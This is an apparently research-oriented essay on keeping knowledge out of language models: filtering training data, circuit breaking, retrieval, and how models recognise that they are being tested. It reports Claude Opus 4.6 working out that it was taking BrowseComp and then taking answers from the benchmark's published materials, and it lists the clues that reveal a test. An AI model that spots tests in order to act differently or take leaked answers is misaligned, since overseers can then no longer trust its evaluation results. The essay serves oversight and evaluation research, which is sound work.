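When the models rated each answer separately, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. In multiple choice, the filtered models kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may come from clues in the options, and some from related biology that the filter left in. Lack of practice with the format probably doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores, because extra training on other multiple-choice questions raised both filtered and unfiltered models' scores by about two points.

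The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on the kind of papers that the test questions came from. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the models had improved but still scored below the original unfiltered model. The researchers also tested *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model so that its internal processing is disrupted when the input concerns a forbidden subject. Circuit breaking wore off quickly under the same training. It also wore off when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had no such effect on the filtered models. This fits the view that circuit breaking hides stored facts, whereas filtering leaves little to recover.

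The 10,000 steps of further training took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to do that could probably continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to get than computing time, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

The researchers also trained filtered models on false information. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers with errors, then mixed these versions into the final stage of training. This often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers familiarised the models with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them notice clues in the questions.

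Filtering may not work as well for knowledge about people. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works best for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, rather than for general tendencies such as using toxic language, which filtering has not reliably removed. Someone's date of birth is knowledge of this precise kind. But evidence that people make mistakes is spread throughout mathematics and code, so a developer could not remove it by dropping 9% of the documents.

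### Putting the answer in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether their filtered models could use the missing knowledge if someone supplied it. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The models saw only the questions in the closed-book version of the test, and also saw the relevant abstract in the open-book version.

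The filtered model scored close to random guessing in the closed-book test, but almost as well as the unfiltered model in the open-book test, where it was given text to consult. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, which led the work, suggests that a small gap remained because the best performance may draw on both stored knowledge and the supplied text.

A single abstract nearly closed a gap on this test, while 300 million tokens of further training had not closed the gap on WMDP-Bio. The comparison slightly favors retrieval, because each abstract contained the answer to its question, whereas the training papers had to cover a whole exam. But a user who wants one answer doesn't need a model that can pass the exam.

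The test measured only P(use, if found) from the formula above. The researchers asked about the missing fact directly and supplied the passage, so the models never had to identify a gap, write a query or choose between sources. EleutherAI compares this to a search system with perfect retrieval and no irrelevant or conflicting results. The questions were meant to be trivial to answer with the abstract, so they also barely tested whether the models could combine facts from several places. The filtered models had been trained on plenty of ordinary English and other science, which probably helped them understand the abstracts. A model trained on almost nothing about people might do worse with a page about people.

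The models were also small by current standards and had no special training in following instructions. A larger model would probably understand text better, so the results are more likely to understate than overstate what a capable filtered model could do with a supplied passage.

Filtering alone did not stop models from answering the biology questions correctly when the abstract was in the prompt, but filtered models with circuit breaking resisted doing so. No model withstood further training on the biology papers followed by a prompt containing the abstract. That attack requires access to the weights or to a service that lets users train the model, so combining filtering with circuit breaking protects best when the developer allows neither kind of access.

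Shumailov and colleagues had predicted this weakness of filtering. They coined the term *ununlearning* for using context to give a model knowledge that it has lost or never had. They conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs for as long as people use it. They expect such filters to have limits too, partly because whether a request is harmless can depend on its context.

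### Filtering single tokens

Later work made the filtering more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights while trying to keep related biology. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents because a document on another subject may contain a few medical sentences. They cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

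Token filtering removed as much medical knowledge as document filtering and did less damage to knowledge of biology. Its effect also grew with model size. At 1.8 billion weights, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and the token-filtered ones gave far fewer correct answers to common health questions.

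The prediction test also gives some evidence of how well a model can use medical text in its context, since a model predicting the next token of an article can use all the preceding text. The token-filtered model did badly even with that help, which suggests that heavy filtering can make a subject harder for a model to read as well as harder to remember. But predicting an article's exact wording is much harder than finding an answer stated in it, so these scores don't show how the model would do on an open-book test like that of O'Brien and colleagues.

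Rathi and Radford filtered medical tokens in two ways, which may have different effects on how well the model reads medical text. In one, the model still sees the tokens during training but doesn't learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them. Rathi and Radford note that a model that sees the tokens may learn something about how to represent them. If so, it might also understand more of a medical page it finds later, so a developer who plans to allow search may prefer the placeholder.

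### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began testing the same question on people in the Nth Country Experiment. It wanted to know whether a country without access to secrets could design a nuclear weapon too. The "Nth country" was whichever one might get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, has collected the documents released so far.

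The laboratory gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished PhDs in physics. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could use only published literature, computers and other unclassified technical help, and had to avoid any contact with secret material. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have told them they were on the right track.

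The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it lasted from spring 1964 to April 1967 and took three person-years. It ended with a design on paper and a hypothetical test. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, later told government audiences that the experiment had been a success. A State Department notice called the design workable. Decades later, Dobson recalled Frank telling him that the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

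The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points out that the published parts of the report don't show that anyone but the physicists who designed the weapon expected it to work as planned. The laboratory's own reviewers wrote that confidence in the predicted yield seemed unwarranted. The reviewers' calculations, made with programs that the physicists didn't have, didn't match two of the physicists' numbers. Wellerstein also finds Dobson's recollection too vague to settle the matter.

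Frank's statement to government audiences, which the National Security Archive published in 2025, partly answers this objection by showing that a senior weapons designer called the experiment a success at the time. But it doesn't say how well the weapon would have worked, and censors have blacked out the technical conclusions. The experiment is good evidence that capable outsiders could make a lot of progress using a library, but weaker evidence that their weapon would have performed as they predicted.

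Outsiders also can't separate what the physicists looked up in the library from what they worked out, because the censors removed the list of publications they used. Frank said that the three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the scientists at Los Alamos during the Second World War did not. A model in a comparable position would have strong general skills and could identify exactly which facts it lacked, unlike the model that schedules an examination without having learned that people eat.

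Some of what weapons designers know was never written down. Frank argued that a few stolen papers would transfer much less understanding than the public imagined, because much of the skill comes from practice and from working with experienced colleagues. Retrieval has the same limit when a model looks up information about a person. The model may find a checker's published work without learning which mistakes that checker tends to miss, if nobody has recorded them.

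### Absence claims when search is allowed

A developer who gives a filtered model web search can still say that its weights lack a fact, and a closed-book test can still provide evidence for this. But whether the model can produce the fact now depends as much on the sources it can reach as on the model itself, so a claim that it cannot may become false as soon as someone connects a search engine. That claim is safest for facts that no reachable source contains or implies, such as a random number in a bank's private files. If the fact is on a public web page, a developer can usually claim only that the model is unlikely to look for it or to understand what it finds.

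The difference between stored and retrieved facts can still help with oversight. A model can use a stored fact without leaving a trace, but it has to send a query to a search engine to retrieve one, and the developer can log that query. If a mathematics model starts searching for the names of the people who check its proofs, the developer can see this in the log. The log is less useful once the model has read a page, because the page stays in the context and the model can use it again without another query. The page may also contain facts the model didn't search for, including facts about the model itself or the test it is taking.

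O'Brien and colleagues remark that a model with search probably gives a malicious user little extra help, because the user could do the same search. The Nth Country Experiment suggests some caution about this, since three strong physicists with a library still needed three person-years, and a model that reads and combines sources quickly might shorten that kind of work. The remark also doesn't address the main worry about domain-restricted models. If a developer wants a system to know nothing about its overseers, giving it search is a problem even though the overseers could find the same information themselves.

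Withholding search avoids much of this risk but makes the model less useful, especially for hard factual questions. A closed-book model may get most of these wrong even with reasoning. A mathematics model loses less because it can derive many results and check them with code. But it cannot read papers published after its training, and it may spend days proving a theorem that somebody has already proved.

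There are compromises between open web search and no search. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive material in a separate database and connect it only for trusted users. This works only if the company controls the software around the model, so it offers no protection once the weights are public. For a mathematics model, a developer could allow searches of a fixed, vetted collection of papers. The collection would need updating, and its papers would still contain clues about their authors unless someone removed those clues. Users could also paste in papers themselves, but the developer would not control what the model reads, and the first page of a paper usually gives the authors' names, universities and email addresses.

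## How a model can work out facts about itself

A model with a search engine may open a page that describes language models, the tests developers give them, or the test it is taking. A developer who wants a domain-restricted model to know nothing about itself therefore has to consider whether the model could work out that such a page is about it.

### General and self-locating knowledge

A model can store general knowledge, such as the fact that language models exist and that developers test them. "I am a language model, and this is a test" is *self-locating knowledge*, because the model must also know which of the things described is itself. In 1977 the philosopher John Perry illustrated this distinction with an amnesiac lost in a library. The man can read a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library and still not know that the biography is his or which floor he is on. He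 could learn the floor from a number on the wall, but not from more books of the same kind.

Ordinary assistants get some self-locating knowledge from their developers, who train them to state what they are and who made them. That statement is true whenever the model runs, so the weights can store it. Whether the present conversation is a test varies from run to run while the weights stay the same, so the evidence has to come from the context. Let T be the statement that this run is a test, and C the context. Bayes' rule gives

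P(T | C) / P(not T | C) = [P(T) / P(not T)] × [P(C | T) / P(C | not T)]

The weights may encode roughly how common tests are and what they look like. But if a developer copies the test questions from real conversations, so that the context is equally likely in a test and in ordinary use, the last ratio is 1. If 1% of such conversations are tests, the model's best estimate of the chance that it is being tested is 1%, and more reasoning cannot improve that estimate. When the contexts differ, longer reasoning can help the model notice the difference or decide where to look for more clues.

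### Where the clues come from

The wording of a task is usually the first clue that it is a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists several features that mark a test, including vocabulary specific to evaluations, a tool for submitting answers, and unusual formality. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 adds impossible tasks to this list. When the model had to use an empty database, it wrote that this might be a test scenario. When it had to prove a theorem that fails for n = 0 and n = 1, it wrote that the problem might be testing whether it noticed.

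A developer can weaken these clues by taking test questions from real use and checking that each one has a solution. In mathematics, the wording may be a weaker clue even without these steps, because formal questions are normal and people often try to prove things that turn out to be false.

A model can also learn about its weights by reading its own earlier output. For example, it could write down what it recalls about each recent year and estimate when its training data ended from where the entries run out. Its writing style is another possible clue. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, note that trained classifiers can identify with high accuracy which model wrote a text. It is less clear whether models recognise their own writing, because two of the studies the paper cites found above-chance recognition while another found that ten models mostly failed. Starting every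 task with an empty context removes the earlier output, but a model that reasons in writing still produces new output as it works.

A model can use the clock to work out how long ago its training data ended. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 on web data up to May 2025 and released it in February 2026, so if the model had estimated when its data ended, it could work out at release that about nine months had passed. It could also time a calculation to learn something about the computer's speed. A clock that doesn't advance during an hour of work would suggest a simulation. Withholding the clock hides the date only if the developer also removes dates from files and web pages, and an obviously false date could make a model suspicious.

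Files and software can give a model much more direct clues. One request in Anthropic's tests mentioned a file called "alignment_probes" in a folder called "evals", which would be a strong clue to a model that had read about AI safety research. A sandbox may also contain logs of earlier runs or packages for running language models. Tool instructions can be clues too. In some of its search tests, Anthropic tells the model how many tokens it may use before it must answer, and few readers other than language models have a token limit. A developer could reduce these clues by providing a bare code interpreter with neutral file names and enforcing the limit without announcing it, but the model could then no longer plan its work around the limit.

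A model can compare clues from its current run with public documents that describe existing tests, but it can't work out what is happening in the run from those documents alone. Anthropic gave an early version of Opus 4.6 a question about animal welfare, laid out like the prompts in a well-known experiment from December 2024. The model referred to instructions from Jones Foods, a fictional company in that experiment, although the prompt didn't mention the company. The final version no longer did this, but when Anthropic used a second model to describe the final version's internal states in words, the descriptions still mentioned Jones Foods and December 2024.

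To remove this source, a developer would have to filter such documents out of the training data and block them in search. This should exclude fairly little that a mathematics model needs, although some papers on optimisation and statistics also discuss language models.

### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had used clues like these to identify a test it was taking as BrowseComp, a public set of 1,266 questions from OpenAI whose answers are hard to find on the web. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, the model did this on two of the questions and then got the answers from the test's published materials.

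Anthropic used a set-up in which one copy of the model divides the work among other copies, which search the web and run code. In one of the two cases, the copies first searched for the answer in the ordinary way, going through about 30 million tokens on dozens of sites in twelve languages. Anthropic limited a single copy working alone to 10 million tokens per question.

After hundreds of failed searches, the model wrote that the question might come from GAIA, another test for AI systems. Anthropic attributes this guess to the question being so specific that it looked contrived. The failed searches were also evidence, because a real user's question seldom has a single definite answer that hundreds of searches miss. The model also considered whether the question had no answer and was meant to test whether an AI would admit that. It then went through a list of known tests, ruled out GAIA after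 checking 122 of its questions, and eventually found BrowseComp. In one case it confirmed the answer with a normal web search before submitting it, and in the other it didn't check.

The model tried the same approach on 16 other problems, but technical obstacles stopped it. In four cases, the model never gave a usable answer because it had switched entirely from looking for the answer to looking for the test. Anthropic did not class the behaviour as an alignment failure, because nobody had told the model to limit its search.

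The Decoder reports rates of 0.87% with several copies of the model and 0.24% with one. These rates appear to measure something broader than identifying the test. The changelog of Anthropic's system card lists 11 "unintended solutions" with several copies and 3 with one, and dividing these by 1,266 gives the two rates. The two successes amount to 0.16%, and all 18 attempts to 1.4%. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran the 11 problems, the model still solved eight, so it often didn't need that material.

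The model had learned from training that such tests exist, and it named GAIA before it had found any page about the test it was taking. It may also have read about BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in April 2025, a month before the model's web data ends. Its searches supplied the evidence that linked this general knowledge to the task.

A domain-restricted model that had never read about AI tests could run the same failed searches and conclude only that the question was very hard. It could still read about such tests online, but it would have less reason to look for them. Without web access, it might still suspect a test but could not identify it this way.

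### How well models recognise tests

Opus 4.6 became suspicious without anyone asking it about tests. Most measurements use the easier task of having a model judge whether a transcript comes from a test or real use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. They compiled 20 questions (some from an earlier study), such as "Do you think the interaction is from an evaluation of the language model?" For each model, they used a fifth of the transcripts to pick the questions that worked best, up to a maximum of five. A transcript's score is the share of those questions that the model answers with "test".

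The researchers report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best scores were 0.83 overall, compared with a human baseline of 0.92, and 0.95 on tasks in which a model acts through tools. The two studies used different transcripts, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 is only weak evidence of progress.

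Part of the score may reflect which model wrote the transcripts. Li and colleagues found that all the models they compared, including those from OpenAI and Google, judged conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. For real conversations, the identity of the model that wrote them explained 11.25% of the variation in scores; ideally it would explain none. Replacing up to the last nine messages with newly generated ones did not remove the effect. A developer who tests a model by continuing real conversations may therefore leave a clue in the style of the earlier replies.

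The answers also depend on the question. On realistic programming and office tasks taken from tests, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive behind the exchange, but did so about nine times in ten when asked where the exchange came from.

Even a model with a high AUROC may not be able to identify tests in everyday use, because tests are rare. Suppose a model flags 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.88. If one conversation in a thousand is a test, the model will raise about 250 false alarms for every test it catches. If it behaved differently whenever it suspected a test, it would usually be wrong, but it would still behave differently in most tests.

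Models also differ in how often they mention tests unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models' answers to prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, using 3,000 answers per model. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model suspected a test. Li and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming. A model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it has not recognised one, since *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that a simple probe could tell tests from non-tests using a Llama model's hidden states.

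All of these models were trained on a wide range of text about AI, so their scores are weak evidence of how a model without that background would perform. Repeating the experiment with a model whose training data contained nothing about AI tests would show how much recognition depends on such text.

### Whether models can predict their own behaviour

A model's behaviour follows from its weights and its input, so facts about how it would behave are implied facts. In principle, a model could work them out without outside clues, for instance by working through a hypothetical question and observing its own answer. If it has this kind of *privileged access*, it should predict its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same evidence.

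An experiment by Binder and colleagues seemed to show this. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rival explanation, that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) similarly notes that differences in training data or design may give one model an advantage without any introspection.

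Blandfort and Pawar tested 12 models that had no special training. They measured how each model behaved under different conditions in nine evaluations. One evaluation measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. They then compared several ways of predicting these rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

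| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's own answer, given its record under other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model's answer, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's own answer, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
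| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

If models had much privileged access, their answers about themselves should have predicted their behaviour better than their answers about AI agents in general. They predicted it slightly worse (0.24 against 0.28), though the difference could be chance. Asking a model about itself mainly made its answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

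The results are consistent with a little self-knowledge. When given the exact questions, the model gave answers that added some information beyond the other models' average behaviour. Training a model on its own record also improved its predictions, but the training changed its behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it had behaved before.

Models seem to do better at explaining a particular answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by unrelated models that had given the same answers. It reports that the models' own explanations were more useful for predicting their behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. This held for Gemma 3 models, which had no separate reasoning trace to draw on. Blandfort and Pawar suggest why explaining one answer might be easier than describing a general tendency. A property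 of one answer may be present in the computation that produces it, but no single computation contains the rate at which a model gives in to users across many conversations.

Researchers have also tested whether a model can detect changes to its hidden states. In one experiment, Anthropic's models sometimes detected when researchers had added the representation of a concept to those states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, later ran a similar test on four open models and added cases in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported tampering in those cases too, even when their instructions explained the difference. They may have detected something unusual without being able to identify its source.

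*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. At present, models seem to learn more about their own behaviour from text about AI systems and records of their past actions than from introspection. A developer can withhold both the text and the records, so a domain-restricted model might be quite poor at predicting its own behaviour.

### Byrnes's self-unaware oracle

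In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes building an *oracle*, a system that only answers questions, with no self-locating knowledge. It would learn a detailed model of the world by predicting missing pieces of data, but nothing in that model would be marked as "me". It might learn from the news that an AI project uses a certain supercomputer in Mexico without concluding that it is that project. Byrnes argues that no amount of third-person information yields a first-person view, and compares this to Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is".

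A user would ask the system for predictions. To find a cure for cancer, for example, the user would ask for the most likely scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years, then try the treatment it describes. Byrnes argued that a system that doesn't know it exists would have no reason to protect itself or manipulate its users. He hoped that programmers could keep information about the world strictly separate from information about the system's own operation, and perhaps prove that the two never mix.

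Byrnes accepted that the oracle might come to model itself from the outside. Once newspapers report that an oracle in Mexico has found a cure for cancer, a system that reads them has to predict what that oracle will do next. If it is asked about Alzheimer's disease, it might answer that the scientists in Mexico will consult their oracle. Byrnes suggested asking for scenarios in which the discoverers have no access to an oracle.

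One commenter doubted that anyone knew how to build a self-unaware system. A system that affects the world can often predict it better if it accounts for its own effects, so training for accurate prediction may produce the self-model that Byrnes wanted to avoid. After this exchange, Byrnes withdrew his example of a self-unaware system, an idealised predictor with unlimited computing power. He still thought a suitable design might prevent self-modelling, but agreed that he did not yet have one.

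Another commenter considered removing the evidence instead, so that the oracle wouldn't see the effects of its own answers. He doubted this would work because of his experience at a company that removed personal details from customer data. The data met the legal standard, but the company could still narrow each customer down to about three people. Byrnes agreed that removing the evidence would be very hard, and said he wanted to keep the system from recording its own actions, so that it couldn't connect them with their effects.

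The same commenter argued that even a system without a self-model could cause harm. He imagined a program that tries to fill memory with zeros, stumbles on a security flaw, and ends up flooding other computers with junk traffic without representing any of this. Byrnes distinguished repeating an action that happened to work from planning one by foreseeing its effects. He thought only planning was unusually dangerous, and that it required the system to know how its computations affect the outside world. The commenter replied that evolution has produced complicated results without foresight.

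Byrnes replaced the proposal in August 2019 with *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, and later added a note that he was no longer excited about this direction. The BrowseComp case does not refute him, because Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 with reinforcement learning, which he considered incompatible with his design. But his argument that third-person information is not enough applies only to a system that gets no other kind. Current language models get another kind when they write more than one token, because they read their own earlier tokens. A model can predict text better if it keeps track of what the writer knows and tends to do, and the writer of these tokens is the model itself.

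## Whether a claim of absence must name a budget and a toolset

In one of the two cases where Claude Opus 4.6 identified BrowseComp, it first used about 30 million tokens on ordinary searches. An evaluator who had stopped that run after one million tokens would have seen no sign that the model could identify the test. Without a search tool, the model might never have identified it. A report that the model could not identify the test would therefore have misled readers unless it stated the token budget and the available tools.

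### The argument for stating both

The case for including these settings in an absence claim has four steps:

1. On some questions, a model is more likely to succeed when it has more computation or more tools.
2. Every test gives the model a particular budget and toolset.
3. A failed test therefore shows, at most, that the model does not produce the answer with that budget and toolset.
4. So a claim that rests on the test should state both.

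The first step holds for only some questions. For example, no amount of computation will give a model a random number it never saw. But evaluators seldom know in advance which questions a model could answer with a larger budget, so they have reason to state the settings for all of them.

Aaronson makes a similar argument about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person or a program and tries to tell which it is. Any realistic conversation has a limited length, so a table could in principle list a convincing reply to every possible conversation so far. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but a program that used it would pass. Anyone who claims that no program could pass must therefore say how much time or memory the program may use. Claims that a model cannot work out an implied fact need a limit too. A model with a code interpreter and unlimited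 time could factor RSA-260, so the claim that it cannot is false unless it includes a limit.

An *indexed claim* includes the settings. It has the form "model M, with toolset T and budget b, answers question set Q no better than a stated baseline". Let s(M, T, b, Q) be the share of the questions that the model answers correctly under these conditions, and s₀ the share that the baseline gets right. The claim is then

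s(M, T, b, Q) − s₀ ≤ δ

where δ is a small margin that the evaluator chooses beforehand. Without a margin nobody could confirm the claim, because a limited number of questions cannot show that two rates are exactly equal. Like Halpern and Pucella's algorithmic knowledge, an indexed claim depends on the procedure that produces the answers.

A claim that knowledge is absent at one budget may not hold at smaller ones. Further reasoning can lead a model from a right answer to a wrong one, and in the filler experiments recall got worse when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens. An evaluator should therefore test several budgets, including those people ordinarily use.

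### How much a larger budget helps

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested the first step in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave up to 12 models much larger budgets than usual on seven sets of difficult tasks.

The main experiment used five of the benchmarks and six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made ten separate runs at each task. In five runs, it received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was correct, and in the other five it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. Each run had a limit of 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, counting everything the model read and wrote. When the text of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary. It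 could submit up to 999 answers per run.

FrontierMath contains hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many disciplines. HealthBench grades replies to medical conversations against criteria that doctors wrote. Terminal-Bench tests command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro tests changes to real software. In the table, the lower budget is the most that published evaluations typically allow. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, which makes the rows easier to compare.

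| Benchmark | Tools | Budgets compared (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | command line, Python | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | none | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | command line, Python | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | command line, Python | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
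| HealthBench | none | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The effect of a larger budget has to be judged against the size of the increase. The gain on Terminal-Bench was only 1.3 points, but the budget rose by only 37%. HealthBench is the clearest case of a larger budget making no difference, because the budget rose more than 600-fold.

The two large gains are uncertain. The figures after the ± signs probably describe how much the six models differed. If they are standard deviations, the average gains have standard errors of about 4.5 points on FrontierMath and 4.2 on Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath test also used only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is less than one and a half problems. Some of these public problems may also have been in the training data of newer models.

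The scores also cannot fall as the budget grows, because McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solved from the first correct submission onwards, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. When they scored only the first or only the last submission in runs without feedback, solve rates dropped on most of the benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models reached good answers and then made them worse. The scores therefore measure whether a model ever submitted a correct answer, which is a generous measure of what a user would get.

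### What a flat curve means

If accuracy has stopped rising by the largest budget in a test, an evaluator may hope that no budget would change the result. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a score is still rising at the budget cap with

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

where y is the score in percentage points. The numerator is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, converts it into points per tenfold increase. They call growth weak when g is below 1, which means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

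How much we can conclude from a weak slope depends on the number of runs. Each FrontierMath curve covers 60 runs by one model with one kind of feedback. One extra success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points, which gives a slope of 5.5. A curve is therefore "flat" only if no run first succeeded in the second half of the budget, and a single lucky run would change that classification. With 500 runs on Humanity's Last Exam, a curve can have at most one such success and still be "flat".

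By this measure, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models with existing results on 71 cybersecurity puzzles were still improving at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. An evaluator therefore can't use an older model's curve to decide how large a budget a new model needs.

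Where a curve did level off, the test's stopping rule may have been the cause. A second model ended a run when it judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent. Without feedback, this rule ended 94% of the runs on FrontierMath, 98% on Humanity's Last Exam and all of them on HealthBench. Only 2% of the runs on Humanity's Last Exam used up their 5 million tokens. The flat part of the curve therefore mostly reflects models that repeated an answer until the rule stopped them. A claim of absence should report how many tokens the model used as well as how many it was allowed.

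Scores also depend on how the budget is divided between runs. McFadyen and colleagues recalculated the scores as if the tokens of one long run had been split among ten separate runs, counting a success if any of them succeeded. The average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On HealthBench, the share of conversations in which a model beat a fixed quality threshold rose from 50% to 78%, although longer single runs had produced almost no improvement. The FrontierMath score rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%. A budget such as "10 million tokens" is therefore incomplete without the number of runs and the rule for combining their results.

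McFadyen and colleagues tried only one simple way of running the models and regard their results as a lower limit on what more computation can achieve. They suggest that HealthBench scores may be flat because the models lacked the medical knowledge, because the grading could not detect further improvement, or because the set-up did not suit the task. Only the first explanation would support a claim that the knowledge is absent.

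Published evaluations often omit the information a reader needs to judge a claim of absence. Of 61 earlier sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined, 42 omitted the token budget and 28 omitted the number of answers the model could submit.

### From missing ability to missing knowledge

None of these benchmarks was designed to detect whether a model lacks knowledge about humans or about itself. The models were trained on broad data, and many of their errors were probably failures to solve a problem with the knowledge they had. A domain-restricted model that fails a question about people may instead lack the knowledge it needs to start answering.

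An 11.7-point gain in mathematics therefore can't be used to estimate how much a tenfold budget would help a mathematics model learn about its overseers. The finding that a low score at one budget can have several causes still applies, and the score alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

How much the budget matters should depend on the kind of fact the model seems to lack. An implied fact with a long derivation resembles a FrontierMath problem, so a test with a budget of a few thousand tokens may badly underestimate what the model can work out. For stored facts, most of the benefit of reasoning in the recall experiments came early. For a random number the model never saw, accuracy should stay at the level of guessing at any budget.

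The experiment also provides no evidence about adding tools, because each benchmark had the same toolset throughout. Its correctness feedback works much like a tool, however, because each rejection gives the model outside information, so a claim of absence should list such feedback as part of the toolset. O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test is more relevant to adding tools, since a single abstract in the prompt nearly closed the gap between filtered and unfiltered models.

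### Subtracting lucky guesses

Suppose an evaluator asks a model in which month one of its overseers was born, tells it after each submission whether it was correct, and gives credit if any submission is correct. A model that knows nothing about the overseer will find the month within twelve tries. In general, a model that can list k candidates, including the right one, will find it within k tries. The 999 submissions in McFadyen and colleagues' experiment would be enough to try every whole number from 1 to 999.

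The rule against repetition does not stop a model from guessing all twelve months, because the guesses all differ. Removing the feedback doesn't stop it either if any correct submission still counts. The model can then score full marks without knowing which month is right. McFadyen and colleagues recognized part of this problem and removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

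Guessing may still explain some of the gain on the remaining questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. The models often made many short attempts and needed 12 or 13 submissions for most of their improvement. This is consistent with partly working through lists of candidates, although feedback can also help a model that is reasoning properly, by prompting it to try another approach. On FrontierMath, the gain was nearly the same with feedback (11.9 points) as without (11.4), so guessing is a less likely explanation there.

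To subtract the guesses, an evaluator needs to know how many to expect. The usual formula for pass@k, given for example in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), is the average over all questions of

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the chance that one attempt at the question succeeds. For a blind guess at a month, p is 1/12, so twelve independent guesses include the right one 65% of the time. A model that never repeats itself does better and reaches 100%.

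An evaluator should measure this baseline with the same number of attempts as the model gets, which is safer than calculating it from an average success rate. Two models with the same average can score differently over several attempts. A model that always answers the same tenth of the questions correctly and always misses the rest scores 10% however many attempts it gets, while one with a 10% chance on every question scores about 65% with ten attempts.

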